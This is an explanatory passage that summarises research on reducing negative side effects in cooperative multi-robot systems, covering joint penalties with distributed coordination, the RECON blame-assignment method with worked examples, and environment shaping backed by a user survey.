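A person who watches one robot at a time will miss some harm. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that push boxes over a floor that makes a loud noise when neighbouring robots push at the same time. Each robot is quiet on its own, so a person who judged its actions separately would approve all of them.

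The penalty therefore has to score combinations of actions, and these multiply quickly. Seven robots with four moves each have 4⁷ = 16,384 joint actions for every arrangement of the robots. Choudhury and colleagues reduce the number by assuming that small, known groups cause the harm, so the total penalty is a sum over groups:

R_N(s, a) = Σ R_g(s_g, a_g), summing over the groups g,

where s_g and a_g are the states and actions of the robots in group g. If only pairs matter, seven robots form 21 pairs with 16 joint actions each, or 336 in total. People's feedback on some of these combinations trains a model that predicts the penalty for the rest.

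The robots then use Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. Each robot learns its task values independently and keeps only the actions within its slack. The robots learn the values for noise jointly and exchange messages to find the best combination of the remaining actions.

Coordination matters because the right action for one robot depends on what the others do. Suppose two neighbouring robots can each push or wait, and pushing at the same time makes noise, which has a penalty of 10. If each learns alone that pushing tends to be noisy, both may wait, then both push on the next step and make the noise anyway. If they choose together, they can take turns, and only one loses a move.

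Choudhury and colleagues tested the method in two domains. It did better than methods without coordination, in which robots either learned independently or each took an equal share of the group's penalty. Its best result in the box-pushing domain was a 90% reduction in side effects with seven robots.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, object that this kind of joint optimisation becomes intractable with many robots. In their method, RECON, a central monitor already knows the joint penalty, either from its designers or from human feedback. It divides the penalty among the robots, and each one then replans alone. To find a robot's share, the monitor calculates how far the penalty would have fallen if that robot had been in the least harmful alternative condition, such as carrying a smaller shelf:

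b_i = ½(R* + ε + reduction_i), and robot i's share = R_N × b_i / Σ b_j, summing over all robots j.

R* is the largest joint penalty possible, and ε is a tiny constant. Suppose three robots block a corridor, incurring the maximum penalty of 10. Two carry large shelves, and either could have cut the penalty by 6 by carrying a small one instead. The third already has a small shelf and could not have reduced the penalty. The values of b are 8, 8 and 5, so the robots' shares of the penalty are 3.8, 3.8 and 2.4.

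The blameless robot still gets almost a quarter of the penalty because R* gives every robot a minimum share. If the worst possible jam had a penalty of 100, the shares would be almost equal, at 34%, 34% and 32%. Making each share proportional to the reduction alone would avoid this, but cases in which no robot could have helped would need a separate rule.

RECON nevertheless reduced side effects more than the other methods in simulations of underwater sampling, a kitchen and a warehouse. Replanning took about 12 minutes for 100 warehouse robots, but more than three hours in the kitchen. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tested two real robots in a layout where some harm was inevitable. RECON cut the share of harmful states they encountered from 40% to 10%, while a competing method that added a concern for others to each robot's reward raised it to 47%, so a badly divided penalty can be worse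 than none. The penalties came from a formula, so the experiments don't show how well people would judge joint effects.

### Changing the room instead of the robot

If rugs cover the whole floor, no amount of feedback will find a clean route, but a person can roll up a rug or cover it with a sheet. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, turn this into a procedure for choosing among a list of possible changes:

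1. The robot plans for its task alone and shows the person some sample trips.
2. The person estimates the harm. If it is tolerable, the procedure stops.
3. Otherwise, the person picks the change with the greatest benefit, which is the expected reduction in the penalty minus the cost of the change. If no change is worth its cost, the procedure stops.
4. The robot replans for the changed room. If it can no longer do its task within the slack, the person rejects the change.
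5. The person compares the harm with the best layout so far, keeps the better of the two, and returns to step 2 with the remaining changes.

In the box problem, pushing the box over the rug has a penalty of 5 per cell. Removing the rug takes 0.4 units of effort per cell, and covering it takes 0.2. If the rug has 12 cells and the route crosses three, removing it has a net benefit of 15 − 4.8 = 10.2 and covering it has a net benefit of 15 − 2.4 = 12.6, so the person tries covering it first. This calculation requires harm and effort to be measured in the same unit. Slack was meant to avoid that kind of conversion between harm and task time. The effort can also be spread over all the trips that benefit from the change.

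Covering the rug is more reliable than moving it, because a cover protects the rug whichever route the robot takes. If the robot's plan ignores rugs, moving the rug doesn't change the robot's route, so moving it off that route keeps it clean for the current delivery. But the robot may dirty the rug again on a different delivery.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that after the procedure, the robot can still do its task within the slack and the harm is no greater than before. They don't guarantee that the harm becomes tolerable, because the list may contain no change that reduces it enough, or none that is worth the effort. The proof assumes that the person knows the robot's exact policy, but in practice the person infers it from sample trips. The 2022 version of the algorithm is the better one to implement, because the 2021 listing returns the last layout it accepted for testing instead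 of the best one.

In the box simulations, five sample trips or fewer were enough to find a change that removed all the harm, avoidable or not, and the robot needed no slack. In the 2022 driving simulations, ten trips were enough when the procedure could test every change, but some harm remained when it could test only four. Learning from approvals did worse than shaping in these experiments, but the comparison gave shaping an advantage because the robots lacked the features they needed to learn from feedback.

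The advantage may be larger for a fleet, because filling a pothole helps every car that uses the road. The simulations included up to 300 cars, each with its own budget of 500 answers, so teaching all of them could take 150,000 answers.

A survey collected 180 valid responses about a household robot and 180 about self-driving cars. For the robot, 74% of respondents were willing to put down a protective sheet, and 64% of those, or just under half of all respondents, would pay $10 for it. For self-driving cars, 92.5% would install a sensor that slows the car at potholes, but this is a change to the car, so it is little evidence of willingness to change the surroundings.

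Even willing users may be unable to make a change. A passenger can't repair a city's roads, and a landlord might not let a tenant take up a carpet. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that a permanent change can interfere with the robot's later tasks or with other robots. For example, a rug moved out of one robot's way may end up on another's route.
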